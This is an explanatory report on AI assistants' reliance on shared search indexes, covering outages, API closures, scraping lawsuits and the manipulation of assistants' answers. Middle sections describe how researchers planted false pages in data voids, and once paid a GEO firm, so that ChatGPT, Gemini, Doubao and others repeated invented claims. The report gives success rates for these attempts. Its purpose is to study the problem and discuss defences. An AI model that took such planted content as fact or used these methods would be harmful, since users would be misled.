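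Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several apparently separate services because they share a component. Someone who switched from DuckDuckGo to Ecosia or ChatGPT that morning would have run into the same fault. The same outage today would probably disrupt ChatGPT less, because it now has its own index. Its business accounts may be an exception, because they seem to rely more on Bing.

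Cloudflare's failure on November 18, 2025 had a different effect, because Cloudflare carries traffic to websites and has no search index. Cloudflare traced the failure to a change in a database's permissions, which caused the database to produce duplicate entries in a file that Cloudflare's software uses to tell bots from people. The file doubled in size and became too large for the software to load, so the software crashed on machines around the world. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the new versions were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Its engineers initially suspected an attack. The failure began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all systems were working normally by 17:06.

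Visitors to X and many other sites saw an error page. Many people couldn't get into ChatGPT or Claude because both used Cloudflare for their websites, although the fault had nothing to do with their models or search suppliers. Sites on an older version of Cloudflare's software stayed up, but the software scored every visitor as a bot, so any site that blocked bots also blocked people.

An outage like this can also stop an assistant from opening pages. If the manufacturer of the baby monitor used Cloudflare, ChatGPT might have been unable to fetch the full recall notice that afternoon, but it could still have quoted the extract in its index. Stored copies can make answers out of date, but they help when the live page is down. Cloudflare failed again for about 25 minutes on December 5, after a change to its firewall.

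### Microsoft closes the Bing Search APIs

On May 12, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would close its Bing Search APIs on August 11, giving developers 91 days to move. According to PPC Land (2025), the closure covered both free and paid tiers, and Microsoft stopped accepting new deployments immediately.

Microsoft suggested a replacement, Grounding with Bing Search, which cost $35 per 1,000 searches. PPC Land lists the old rates as $6, $15 and $25, depending on the tier, so the price rose by 40 to 483 percent. The replacement also worked only inside Microsoft's Azure agent service, which cost extra.

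Many developers probably had a bigger problem: they lost access to the raw search results. The old API gave them a list of web pages, which they could filter, reorder and show to users or pass to any language model. With the replacement, a model inside Azure decided whether to search, then read any results and wrote an answer with citations. A search engine can't build a results page from that answer, and a company can't pass the raw results to its own language model.

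*Now AI agents are coming* (heise online, 2025) reports that a Microsoft spokesperson told Wired the closure was part of a strategy to meet demand for AI applications. Brian Brown, Brave's chief operating officer, suspected that Microsoft was acting against competitors and concentrating on large customers. Brave stood to gain the customers that Microsoft dropped, since it was selling searches of its own index for $5 or $9 per 1,000.

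The largest customers seem to have kept their access. Heise online, citing Wired's unnamed sources, reports that DuckDuckGo and others of its size would keep long-term access while small developers lost theirs. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) also mentions reports that DuckDuckGo would be unaffected. DuckDuckGo's agreement with Microsoft apparently protected it from this change of strategy, although it had not protected it from the 2024 outage, a technical fault that hit everyone else too.

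It is unclear how long that protection will last. *Microsoft set to pull the plug on Bing Search APIs*, a discussion on the forum of the British search engine Mojeek, quotes Mojeek's chief executive, Colin Hayhurst, who had heard that some bigger partners were safe. He asked "who didn't make the cut" and how much time the others had. Mojeek sells access to its own index, so it too could benefit from Microsoft's withdrawal. The closure didn't surprise Hayhurst, because Microsoft had raised its prices steeply in 2023. A participant in the discussion adds that later that year Microsoft threatened legal action against paying customers who used Bing's results in AI chat answers, but doesn't name the customers.

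Microsoft returned to this market in June 2026 with Web IQ, which gives developers the retrieved passages themselves and now costs a fifth as much as Grounding with Bing Search did. It is a reasonable replacement, but developers would have had to wait ten months for it. Few products can go that long without search, so most developers would have had to move to another supplier first.

### Why assistants turned to scraped Google results

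Google was never an easy alternative. It sells a Custom Search API, the programmable version of the search boxes it lets other websites install. The API costs $5 per 1,000 searches and limits each customer to 10,000 a day, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Perplexity, which handled 30 million queries a day in March 2025, would have used up that allowance in about 29 seconds.

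Google has stopped accepting new customers for its limited Custom Search API and will shut it down on January 1, 2027. Google also has an API for searching the full web, but offers it only to partners with an agreement. This lets Google decide which of its competitors can use it, and it turned OpenAI down in 2024.

An AI company that loses its search supplier can build its own index, buy results from another index owner, or buy Google's results from a scraper. SerpApi, a scraping company in Texas with about 42 employees, charges roughly $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches. That is well above Google's own price, but SerpApi sells in volumes that Google doesn't. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI was using SerpApi's results in some of ChatGPT's answers about current events, such as news and sports.

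Scraping gives an assistant Google's coverage without Google's consent. A scraping company such as SerpApi can sign a contract with its customers, but that contract doesn't oblige Google to keep its results available.

### How Google makes scraping harder

A scraper has to make its automated queries look as if ordinary people sent them. It usually sends them through residential proxies, which are home internet connections that relay other people's traffic, so that the queries reach Google from thousands of households instead of one data centre.

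In January 2025, Google introduced a defence called SearchGuard. When a query arrives from an unrecognised source, SearchGuard sends the browser a small program that requests details about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser runs the program without the user noticing, but most automated systems fail the test and get no results. SerpApi soon got past it by running fake browsers from many network addresses so that they looked like ordinary users, according to its founder, quoted by Novaknown. Google's complaint against SerpApi also alleges that the company would pass the test once and then share the resulting authorisation with other machines around the world.

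Google also made scraping more expensive. Until September 14, 2025, a scraper could request 100 results on one page. Google then removed the option, so getting the same results took ten requests. PPC Land (2026) reports that Semrush, a company that sells search data to marketers, confirmed that the cost of collecting full results had risen tenfold. DataForSEO, which also sells search data, found a workaround that cut its costs by 80 percent, but Google blocked the workaround within five days.

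This change probably mattered much less to AI assistants than to marketers. A company that tracks its clients' rankings may need to know that a page has moved from 80th place to 60th, but an assistant can usually manage with the first page of results and try a different query if that fails.

The restrictions of 2026 were more serious. *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026) reports an account by Ray Grieselhuber, chief executive of the search data company DemandSphere. He said that in early July US authorities, apparently with Google's help, seized one of the world's biggest proxy networks, which belonged to a company called NetNut. Google's security researchers said the network contained about two million devices. The authorities alleged that it was a botnet, a network of machines under someone else's control. NetNut's parent company disputes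 the allegations, and Grieselhuber was also sceptical. DemandSphere spent the rest of the month routing its traffic around the seized network.

Competing scraping companies often rent the same proxies. An AI developer who buys from two scrapers for safety could therefore lose both at once in a seizure like this one, even if Google changes nothing on its site.

Google's blocking then intensified from about September 11. Derek Perkins of Nozzle, another rank-tracking company, said the data it could get from Google had fallen by about 80 percent (Schwartz, 2026, *Google More Successful In Blocking Scrapers & Tracking Tools*). Sistrix, a German competitor, said it was collecting data more slowly. The effects varied between companies. The search consultant Glenn Gabe looked at a website that had almost vanished from Google's results and then fully recovered. Ahrefs' tool showed the recovery, Semrush's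 showed it late, and Sistrix's didn't show it at all. Many tools still weren't fully working on October 12 (Schwartz, 2026, *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now*).

Google also began giving some automated visitors false results instead of blocking them. DemandSphere found false results on roughly 11 percent of the pages it collected each day. Nozzle found them on 8 percent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*. On 58.6 percent of those pages, the websites that Nozzle was tracking had disappeared from the top ten. Both companies sell data collected from Google and have reason to complain about Google. But their figures are more believable because they were also telling customers that some of their own data was wrong.

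False results are worse for an assistant than an error. After an error, the software can try another supplier, but a false results page looks normal, so the model will base its answer on it. If 11 percent of the scraper's searches returned false results, independently of one another, an answer based on four searches would have a 37 percent chance of including at least one false page (1 − 0.89⁴). DemandSphere and Nozzle measured only their own collection, so the rate for the scrapers that supply AI companies could be much higher or lower.

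Grieselhuber thinks AI companies are Google's real target because Google doesn't want them to use its results to answer questions live. That fits Google's refusal to supply OpenAI, but it is one competitor's reading of Google's motives. RESONEO measured ChatGPT's sources in August, before the worst of the blocking, so paid accounts may now get a smaller share of their results from Google.

### Google v. SerpApi

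Google has had less success in court. It sued SerpApi on December 19, 2025 under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work or providing a service that does so. Congress wrote the section with pirated DVDs and software in mind. Google argues in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* that it respects websites' instructions to crawlers while SerpApi overrides them, and that SerpApi resells content Google has licensed from others.

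The law sets damages at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and Google said that SerpApi sent it hundreds of millions of queries a day. SerpApi calculated that even the minimum would total $7.06 trillion, which implies about 35 billion acts. Its annual revenue is a few million dollars, so losing the case would almost certainly have put it out of business and cut off its customers.

To win, Google had to show that SearchGuard controlled access to a copyrighted work with the authority of the work's owner, and that SerpApi had bypassed it. But a search results page consists largely of links and facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

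On July 20, 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed all of Google's claims. Google had described its results as compilations of public information, often shown with a Knowledge Panel, a box of facts and pictures that "may contain some copyrighted content". The judge held that SearchGuard can't be protecting a copyrighted work when a results page contains none, and she dismissed that part of the case permanently.

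For Knowledge Panels that do contain a copyrighted image, the difficulty was whether the copyright owner had authorised Google to keep bots away from it. Google had licences to display such images but hadn't told the court their terms, and permission to display an image doesn't necessarily include authority to block bots. The judge gave Google 21 days to supply the missing facts.

She also rejected several of SerpApi's arguments. A company doesn't have to own the copyright to sue under Section 1201, and disguising automated queries as human ones can count as circumvention. A scraper could therefore still lose if it bypasses a lock that protects copyrighted works with their owners' authority.

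Google filed a narrower complaint on August 10. According to PPC Land (2026), it dropped its arguments about Google Shopping and Google Maps and named four sources of permission: agreements with two unidentified companies, its agreement with Reddit, and its own privacy policy. Google identified only two specific works, a 1921 photograph of the baseball player Babe Ruth and a 1951 photograph of another player, Willie Mays. SerpApi's account of the motion it filed two weeks later says that both photographs are out of copyright and that Google didn't quote any operative words from the agreements.

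The judge rejected all four sources on November 9. According to Schwartz (2026), *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, the judge gave Google until November 30 to try again, or the case would end permanently. Schwartz stresses that the judge has not ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful.

### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit had sued two months before Google did. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) names SerpApi, Perplexity, a proxy service called AWMProxy, and Oxylabs, the Lithuanian scraping company whose name Rudzki later found among ChatGPT's sources. Reddit objects to companies taking its users' posts from Google's results pages instead of paying Reddit for them.

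SerpApi and Perplexity asked the federal court for the Southern District of New York to dismiss the case, but in late July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of it go ahead. The law firm Loeb & Loeb summarizes the reasoning in *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*.

SerpApi argued that the extracts of Reddit posts on Google's pages were too short for copyright protection. The judge replied that the rule against copyrighting short phrases covers things like names and slogans of one to four words. The extracts can run to several sentences, and the judge found that at least some were plausibly original enough to be protected.

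SerpApi and Perplexity also argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone can open in a browser. The judge compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a front door for residents but not for other visitors, which still controls access even though many people walk through the door every day.

To show that copyright owners had authorised the access controls, Reddit pointed to its user agreement and to terms in its partnership with Google that restrict how Google can use the content and require protection from unauthorised access. The judge held that it is enough for a copyright owner to broadly authorise measures to control access, without approving a particular measure by name.

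Perplexity separately argued that Reddit couldn't hold it liable for merely buying scraped data, and mocked the "daisy chain" of steps between Perplexity and any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). The judge found it plausible that Perplexity had itself bypassed SearchGuard, because it set the terms of the searches and ran the queries using SerpApi's tool. This is probably the most important part of the ruling for AI companies, since an assistant that sends queries through a scraper does something very similar.

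The judge dismissed three of Reddit's claims. One was under another part of the DMCA, which concerns locks that prevent copying rather than access, and the other two were under New York law and overlapped with copyright. The judge did not dismiss the claim that SerpApi and Perplexity conspired to bypass SearchGuard.

### Why the rulings point in different directions

| Question | Google v. SerpApi, California | Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity, New York |
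|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue over works it doesn't own? | Yes | Yes |
| Can disguising bots as people count as circumvention? | Yes | Yes |
| Does SearchGuard protect copyrighted works? | Not on results pages that contain none | Plausibly, because some extracts from Reddit are original enough |
| Did the copyright owners authorise it? | Google hasn't shown that they did | Plausibly |
| Result | All claims dismissed, some permanently | Most claims continue |

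The judges agreed on much of the law. Their rulings differed largely because of what each company was trying to protect. Google began by claiming protection for its results pages as a whole, most of which it had no copyright in. Reddit's claim covered posts, including tens of thousands it had written itself, and Reddit could explain what its users and Google had agreed to.

The two courts' treatment of the agreement between Google and Reddit is harder to reconcile. Reddit's account of it was enough in New York to suggest that Google had permission to run SearchGuard, but Google's account was not enough in California. One reason may be that Google quoted Reddit's description of the agreement from the New York case rather than the agreement itself. By late August, neither company had shown the contract to either court. SerpApi also pointed out that Reddit's users own their posts and that Reddit's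 policy describes most of the site as open to everyone.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge asks whether the alleged facts, if true, would support the claim. Reddit still has to prove its allegations, and neither court has to follow the other's ruling.

A final win for Reddit could affect far more than Reddit's posts. A scraper has to bypass SearchGuard before it can see a results page, so it can't check the page for copyrighted extracts first. It could exclude reddit.com from every query, but a newspaper or another forum with a similar agreement could still bring the same claim. Switching to another scraper wouldn't help a developer, because any scraper that bypasses SearchGuard would face the same legal risk.

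AI developers can instead pay for the content directly. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year. OpenAI also has a licence, so it has less need to get Reddit's posts from Google's results. By contrast, Judge Engelmayer accepted as plausible that SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's incentive to buy a licence. A small developer might want a licence but be unable to afford one.

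## Can manipulating one index change the answers of many assistants?

False pages in a shared index, like outages, can affect several assistants at once. In the broadest test so far, invented claims on public websites reached about half of the ten assistants that researchers checked. A planted claim rarely reaches every assistant, and planting works best on subjects that few other pages cover. An index's owner has more power over answers than any outsider, because it decides which pages to rank, demote or remove.

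### From a planted page to an answer

An outsider can publish a page but has no access to the index or the model. To change an answer, the page has to get through five steps:

| Step | Who controls it | What can stop the page |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Index owner | The crawler never finds the site or rarely visits it |
| Indexing | Index owner | Software rejects the page as spam or a duplicate |
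| Ranking | Index owner | Better-known pages fill the top places |
| Retrieval | Assistant | The model words its query differently, or its software drops the page |
| Belief | Assistant | The model ignores the page, doubts it or prefers another source |

The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A page with an 80 percent chance at each of five steps would reach the answer about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

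The first three steps take place in the index, so assistants that share an index also share their outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false page has a 50 percent chance of ranking well in an index and that, if it does, each of four assistants has a 60 percent chance of finding and repeating its claim. On average, 1.2 assistants repeat the claim, whether they share an index or each use a separate one. But the chance that all four repeat it is 6.5 percent with a shared index and 0.8 percent with separate ones. The chance that none repeats it is also higher with a shared index, at 51 percent compared with 24 percent.

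A shared index also lets a manipulator affect more assistants with the same effort. Publishing a page takes the same work however many crawlers read it, but getting it to rank well takes additional effort. If that effort raises the chance of ranking well in a shared index from 50 to 80 percent, the average number of assistants affected rises from 1.2 to 1.9. The same effort spent on one of four separate indexes raises the average only to 1.4.

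### Why data voids are the weak spot

A false page has little competition in a data void, a query for which few reliable pages exist, whereas on a popular subject it has to outrank thousands of others. If a rumour spreads that the Lumo 3 baby monitor overheats, a page blaming parents' phone chargers might be the best match for their questions until the manufacturer or a newspaper responds.

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain filled a data void about himself with an article on his personal website, which took him 20 minutes to write. The article named him the top hot-dog-eating technology journalist and cited a South Dakota championship that didn't exist. Within a day, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Claude did not repeat it.

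This fits what is known about their suppliers, since Claude uses Brave and the others rely at least partly on Google. But Claude may instead have found the article and doubted it, and a single joke isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, ran a much larger test. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31 percent of the 504 answers, nearly always as a citation.

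The result depended heavily on where the researchers had put the page:

| Website | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, more than six years old | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, pages submitted to Google | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, pages not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Planted claims succeeded most often when they were attached to breaking news and least often when they were conspiracy theories, possibly because loaded questions make the models more cautious. Asking sceptically made little difference to whether a planted page appeared. But when the models used one, they expressed doubt in 41 percent of answers to sceptical questions, compared with 16 percent of answers to neutral ones.

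The questions all contained the invented term or claim, so these rates apply to people who have already heard it. A parent who asks only which baby monitors are safe would be much less likely to encounter the planted page.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of large-scale manipulation is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network was writing for AI systems instead of people.

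NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 percent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 percent. In the same month, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also reported that ChatGPT and Gemini used Pravda material in answers without mentioning the sites' links to Russia.

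In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far lower rates. On April 22, 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Eight percent cited a Pravda site, and most of those cast doubt on the claim or the source.

The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds:

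| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major news outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The chatbots could draw on plenty of good journalism when asked whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, but had little except Pravda's own story when asked whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, topics on which there is little reliable material to find. They also criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, withholding its full list of them, and counting some answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. NewsGuard's results include a separate category for debunked claims, but outsiders can't check how it sorted the answers without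 seeing them and the coding rules.

Data voids explain the Pravda citations better than the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Across all four chatbots, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors could be hallucinations, in which a model makes something up.

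Manipulation and data voids can also overlap as explanations, because a manipulator can exploit a void. Alyukov and colleagues think Pravda isn't doing so deliberately, since it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material on many subjects. But a network that publishes nearly 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids by accident. Lawfare describes another way to exploit a void, in which a false story passes through so many fringe outlets that searches for its particular phrases return little else.

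NewsGuard's 33 percent figure is best read as a rate for obscure questions in early 2025, and it is weak evidence about everyday use. The chatbots have also changed since then. In an informal test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false stories NewsGuard tested and linked to fact-checks. These findings concern live search, not text planted in training data.

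### Does generative engine optimisation work?

Many companies try to influence AI answers for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimisation" (GEO) for ways of changing a page so that AI assistants use it more in their answers. Guerra and colleagues report that Aggarwal's team found that adding citations could increase a fifth-ranked page's presence in those answers by up to 115 percent.

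Experiments like this can make GEO look more powerful than it is, because they often start with pages that the assistant has already found. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) tested manipulation of live AI search this way, so a real manipulator would also have had to get a page into the ordinary search results. A University of Illinois lab reports that its method, CORE, can change how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3 rank items in their answers. The lab's research also contributes to a commercial GEO service, so the lab has an interest in the method's success.

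Guerra and colleagues tested the whole chain and found no large effect from the writing features that GEO guides recommend. They could rule out a doubling of the odds of success but not a smaller gain, because only ten of their 56 pages lacked the features. The website's standing mattered far more than these features.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about where people post. They published matching articles about five little-known places on websites that assistants often cite and on others that assistants seldom or never cite. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. In one case, it took 20 posts on a seldom-cited site before any assistant picked one up. In another, 40 posts on the researchers' own site had no effect within a week.

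Websites that assistants cite can be easy to post on. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 of them, and 15 had only low or medium barriers to both. They also paid a generative engine optimization (GEO) company $14 to promote an invented scientific technique. The company published 13 posts within half an hour. Within another hour, Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, was citing one of them and repeating its made-up details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competing pages, so it is weak evidence about what GEO can do for a subject like a well-known brand of running shoe.

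### How far one claim spreads

Very few experiments test whether the same planted claim reaches several assistants. The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who followed ten assistants: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese products.

In the main experiment, researchers posted articles about three subjects on nine websites. Within a week, eight of the ten assistants had cited an article about an invented concept. Only three cited the articles about an invented product, and only three cited those arguing for an opinion on a subject people already discussed online. DeepSeek cited none of the articles.

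They then invented ten more subjects and put three posts about each on websites that assistants often cite. One subject reached no assistant, and the others reached three to eight. The average across all ten was 4.9.

Assistants sometimes cited a planted article without repeating its false claim. In the main experiment, 17.5 percent of answers cited one of the planted articles, but only 7.5 percent repeated its distinctive details. Perplexity cited planted articles on two of the subjects but never repeated their distinctive details.

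Liu and colleagues didn't trace which index each assistant used. Their claims may have spread through shared suppliers, or several crawlers may have found the same posts independently. On average, two assistants shared only about seven of the 20 websites they cited most. Google's AI search and Grok overlapped much more, sharing eight of their top ten.

Guerra and colleagues' figures give a better clue about the role of a shared index. Their new websites fell into two groups, which differed mainly in whether the researchers had submitted the pages to Google. The unsubmitted pages never appeared in any assistant's answers, while the submitted pages appeared in 43 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 30 percent of those from Perplexity's Sonar Pro, although neither product belongs to Google. Most likely, all three assistants could find pages through Google's index, since ChatGPT and Perplexity have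 both used scraped Google results. However, the two groups of pages covered different subjects, and the researchers didn't set out to test this explanation.

Assistants that use the same index can still give different answers. In tests by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot, which searches Bing, cited Pravda sites in about 28 of its 104 answers. ChatGPT cited none, although only months earlier OpenAI had described Bing as an important source for its search. OpenAI may have filtered out the sites, worded its queries differently or relied on another supplier for those questions.

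### Is this an algorithmic monoculture?

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable disaster.

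In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, and chance decides which firm goes first. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared ranking that is slightly more accurate. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the shared one does so 60 percent of the time. Applying one of the ranking models in the paper to these invented figures gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

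| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **Firm uses the shared ranking** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each averages 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would average if neither did. If the shared ranking wrongly puts the best candidate third, both firms miss that person. With separate rankings, the second firm might still choose the best candidate after the first firm misses them.

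This result doesn't carry over neatly to AI assistants because it depends on firms competing for candidates. Only one firm can hire a given candidate, but any number of assistants can cite the same page. The simpler concern about shared errors applies much better. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research on the idea that systems built from the same components tend to fail the same people. Similarly, assistants that search one index tend to miss the same pages.

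Other researchers doubt that monoculture is as harmful as critics fear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) acknowledge that gaming an algorithm is more rewarding when everyone uses the same one, but they argue that when there are many, it may still be worthwhile to pick one and game it. A GEO company can likewise target only ChatGPT. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that combining several algorithms' scores into one can make gaming less worthwhile.

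Assistants are therefore at most a partial monoculture. They may draw on the same pages, but each generates its own queries, selects from the results and gives them its own weighting. The term fits best when a shared index omits a page, because assistants can't select a page they don't receive.

### What suppliers can do about planted pages

Index owners already try to keep out spam, but they reveal little about their methods because spammers could use the details to evade them. This secrecy makes it hard to measure how well the methods work. Guerra and colleagues' unsubmitted pages all failed, which shows that a new page can easily go unnoticed, but probably doesn't show that any filter recognised the pages as false.

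The models' own caution protects users only some of the time. In that experiment, 73 percent of the 149 answers that used a planted page gave no warning. Alyukov and colleagues found that models were more cautious about Pravda, a network that journalists had already exposed. But a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the false claim still presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports".

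Deleting a false page from the web doesn't immediately remove it from assistants' answers. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing them four days later, on the last day of the experiment. Dropping the page from the index is faster, but the index's owner first has to know that the page is false.

Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much an answer can rely on any one website, giving less weight to very new posts, and looking for groups of near-identical articles that appear at the same time. They haven't tested any of these measures, and each has a drawback. Limiting reliance on one website could worsen answers to specialised questions that only that site covers well. Giving less weight to new posts could hide a genuine recall notice when people most need to see it.

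Search engines can also warn users when a query has few reliable results. According to Alyukov and colleagues, the engines do this inconsistently, and researchers know little about whether assistants pass such warnings on. Alyukov and colleagues recommend funding more good journalism on neglected subjects, which would shrink the voids. An assistant could also check several indexes, although a false page may be in all of them.

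It is also hard to say what suppliers should forbid. A shop that writes "best and cheapest smartphones" on its website may be following ordinary marketing advice, yet *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* reports that text closely matching a user's question influences models most. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) argues that rules on GEO should focus on concentration and disclosure. Disclosure would help with cases like the $14 purchase, in which readers could not tell from the page that someone had paid for it.

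### When the index's owner changes the results

An index's owner can change answers without planting content. Liu and colleagues found that Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, took 24.4 percent of its citations from Baidu's websites, 13.7 times the share that other assistants gave those sites. ByteDance's Doubao took 25.9 percent from ByteDance's sites, 13.5 times the others' share, and Tencent's Yuanbao took 14.2 percent from Tencent's, 6.3 times the others' share. The companies may favour their own sites deliberately, or their crawlers may have better access to them.

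Removing a page from an index is more powerful than planting one, because a planted page has to succeed at all five steps, while removal makes a page fail at the first few for every assistant that depends on that index. In June 2021, Bing's image search briefly showed no results for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Microsoft blamed human error. DuckDuckGo, which licensed results from Bing, also showed none.

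Demotion can spread in a similar way. Peec, Rudzki's employer, tells its customers that sites lose visibility in ChatGPT when they drop in Google's rankings. This is more plausible for paid ChatGPT accounts, which rely heavily on Google's results, than for free ones.

A government could achieve the same effect by ordering an index owner to remove a page. None of the experiments described here tested this, so its reach can only be inferred. An order to Google would remove the page from Gemini's searches and from the scraped results that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI's own index and Brave's would still include the page, unless the government ordered those companies to remove it too.

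The UK has introduced rules for how Google itself ranks search results. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), published on June 17, requires Google to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria for unpaid results, including in its AI search features. Google must not consider whether a website's owner buys Google advertising or has exercised a legal right.

Google must generally judge its own services by the same criteria as other companies' services. The CMA allows an exception of up to six months for new search features, so that Google can work out where to place them. Google had asked for the exception to also cover improvements to existing features, but the CMA requires it to apply for approval for those.

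Google must also give website owners notice of important changes to its ranking. They get at least 30 business days if they can act to protect their position, and 15 if the change is significant but they can't. Google doesn't have to reveal information that would help people manipulate its results, so owners get less explanation than some wanted. But a detailed account of the ranking criteria would also help anyone planting false pages.

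A site owner can ask Google to reconsider a penalty that its staff imposed manually, and Google must give a substantive reply. If Google has manually excluded the site from its index, the owner can also use an alternative dispute process. This is the CMA's most direct protection against delisting. It could also help the site appear in other companies' assistants, since a site that returns to Google's results becomes available to companies that scrape them.

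The protection is weaker against changes in Google's software. Owners can report that a change has damaged a UK market, but the process doesn't cover complaints only that one site has fallen below another. Google must notify the CMA once at least 50 publishers have complained about the same change within 30 business days. If a change harmed only a dozen specialist websites on product safety, they couldn't reach that threshold, even if several assistants relied mainly on them for recall news. The requirement also applies only to Google, so it doesn't oblige Microsoft, Brave or OpenAI to explain why a site has disappeared from their indexes.

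## What must Google share with rivals under the US judgment?

A US court has ordered Google to give competitors some of its index data and search data and to license its search results to them. The order is meant to help competitors more directly than the UK's ranking rules, which mainly protect websites. AI companies can apply, but none appears to have received anything yet.

The US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution contracts. In September 2025, he refused to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser or a possible later sale of Android, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered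 Google to share data and results. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) turned that decision into binding rules on December 5. The judgment took effect on February 3, 2026, and lasts six years.

### Who can qualify

Only a "Qualified Competitor" can use these rights. The company must be an actual or potential provider of a general search engine, search text advertisements or a generative AI product in the United States. An AI product counts if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics using public information. ChatGPT and Claude count, but a program that only generates pictures doesn't.

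The company must also meet four conditions:

- It meets data security standards.
- It accepts regular security and privacy audits.
- It shows that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for general search or search text advertising.
- It poses no risk to US national security.

The plaintiffs (the federal government and the states) decide who qualifies. A technical committee of five experts, paid by Google, advises them and monitors Google's compliance.

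Google objected that the case had never been about AI. In the opinion published with the judgment, the US District Court for the District of Columbia replied that chatbots that use web search do much the same job as a search engine, and that Google could otherwise use its power in search to dominate AI. The judge also deliberately added the words "or with" to the third condition, so an AI company doesn't have to build a conventional search engine to meet it, as long as its product competes with one.

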